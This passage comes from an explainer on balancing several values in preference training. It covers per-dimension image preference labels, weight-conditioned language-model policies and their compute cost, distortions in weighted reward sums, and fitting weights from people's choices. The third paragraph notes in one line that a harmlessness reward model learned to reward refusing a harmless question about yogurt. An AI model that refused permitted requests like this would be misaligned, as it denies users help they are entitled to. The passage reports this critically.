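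Jang and colleagues apply a related idea to image generation. For each pair of images, their method records which one wins on each dimension, such as beauty or faithfulness to the prompt, rather than a single overall winner. Their model learned more from conflicting pairs alone than a standard DPO model did from randomly chosen pairs. But these labels don't show whether beauty or faithfulness matters more. Jang and colleagues leave that to the user, who can strengthen either one when generating an image.

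The simplest approach for language models is to train a separate policy for every weighting, but the compute required grows quickly. Lee and colleagues describe several methods that need less. Rewarded Soups trains one policy per value and averages their parameters in the desired proportions, and another method mixes the policies' predictions for each token. Lee and colleagues trained a single policy that takes the weights as part of its prompt, using an algorithm that repeatedly shifted training towards the weightings on which the policy performed worst. Training took about nine hours of GPU time, a tenth of the compute needed to train separate policies for all the weightings.

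A stated weight can still differ from its real effect. If honesty scores vary twice as much as kindness scores, stated weights of 50% each act like 67% for honesty and 33% for kindness, unless the developer rescales the scores first. Each scorer's own training data can also fit more than one weighting of values. The harmlessness model that rewarded refusing a question about yogurt had a clear label and a visible weight, but it had apparently learned to value refusal along with safety. A weighted sum also can't express a rule such as "kindness counts only once a reply is honest enough", whatever its weights.

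This method imposes a weighting if a developer, regulator or user simply picks the numbers. It can also help find one, because separate scorers replace the thousands of unnamed weights in a reward model's last layer with a few named ones that the developer can fit to people's choices. With accurate scorers for honesty and kindness, 1,000 choices at ρ = −0.8 would give a standard error of about 0.07 for the difference between the two weights, compared with 0.22 for 1,000 ordinary pairs. But if half the people hold A's weighting and half hold B's, someone still has to decide whether every user gets the average or each user gets a choice.
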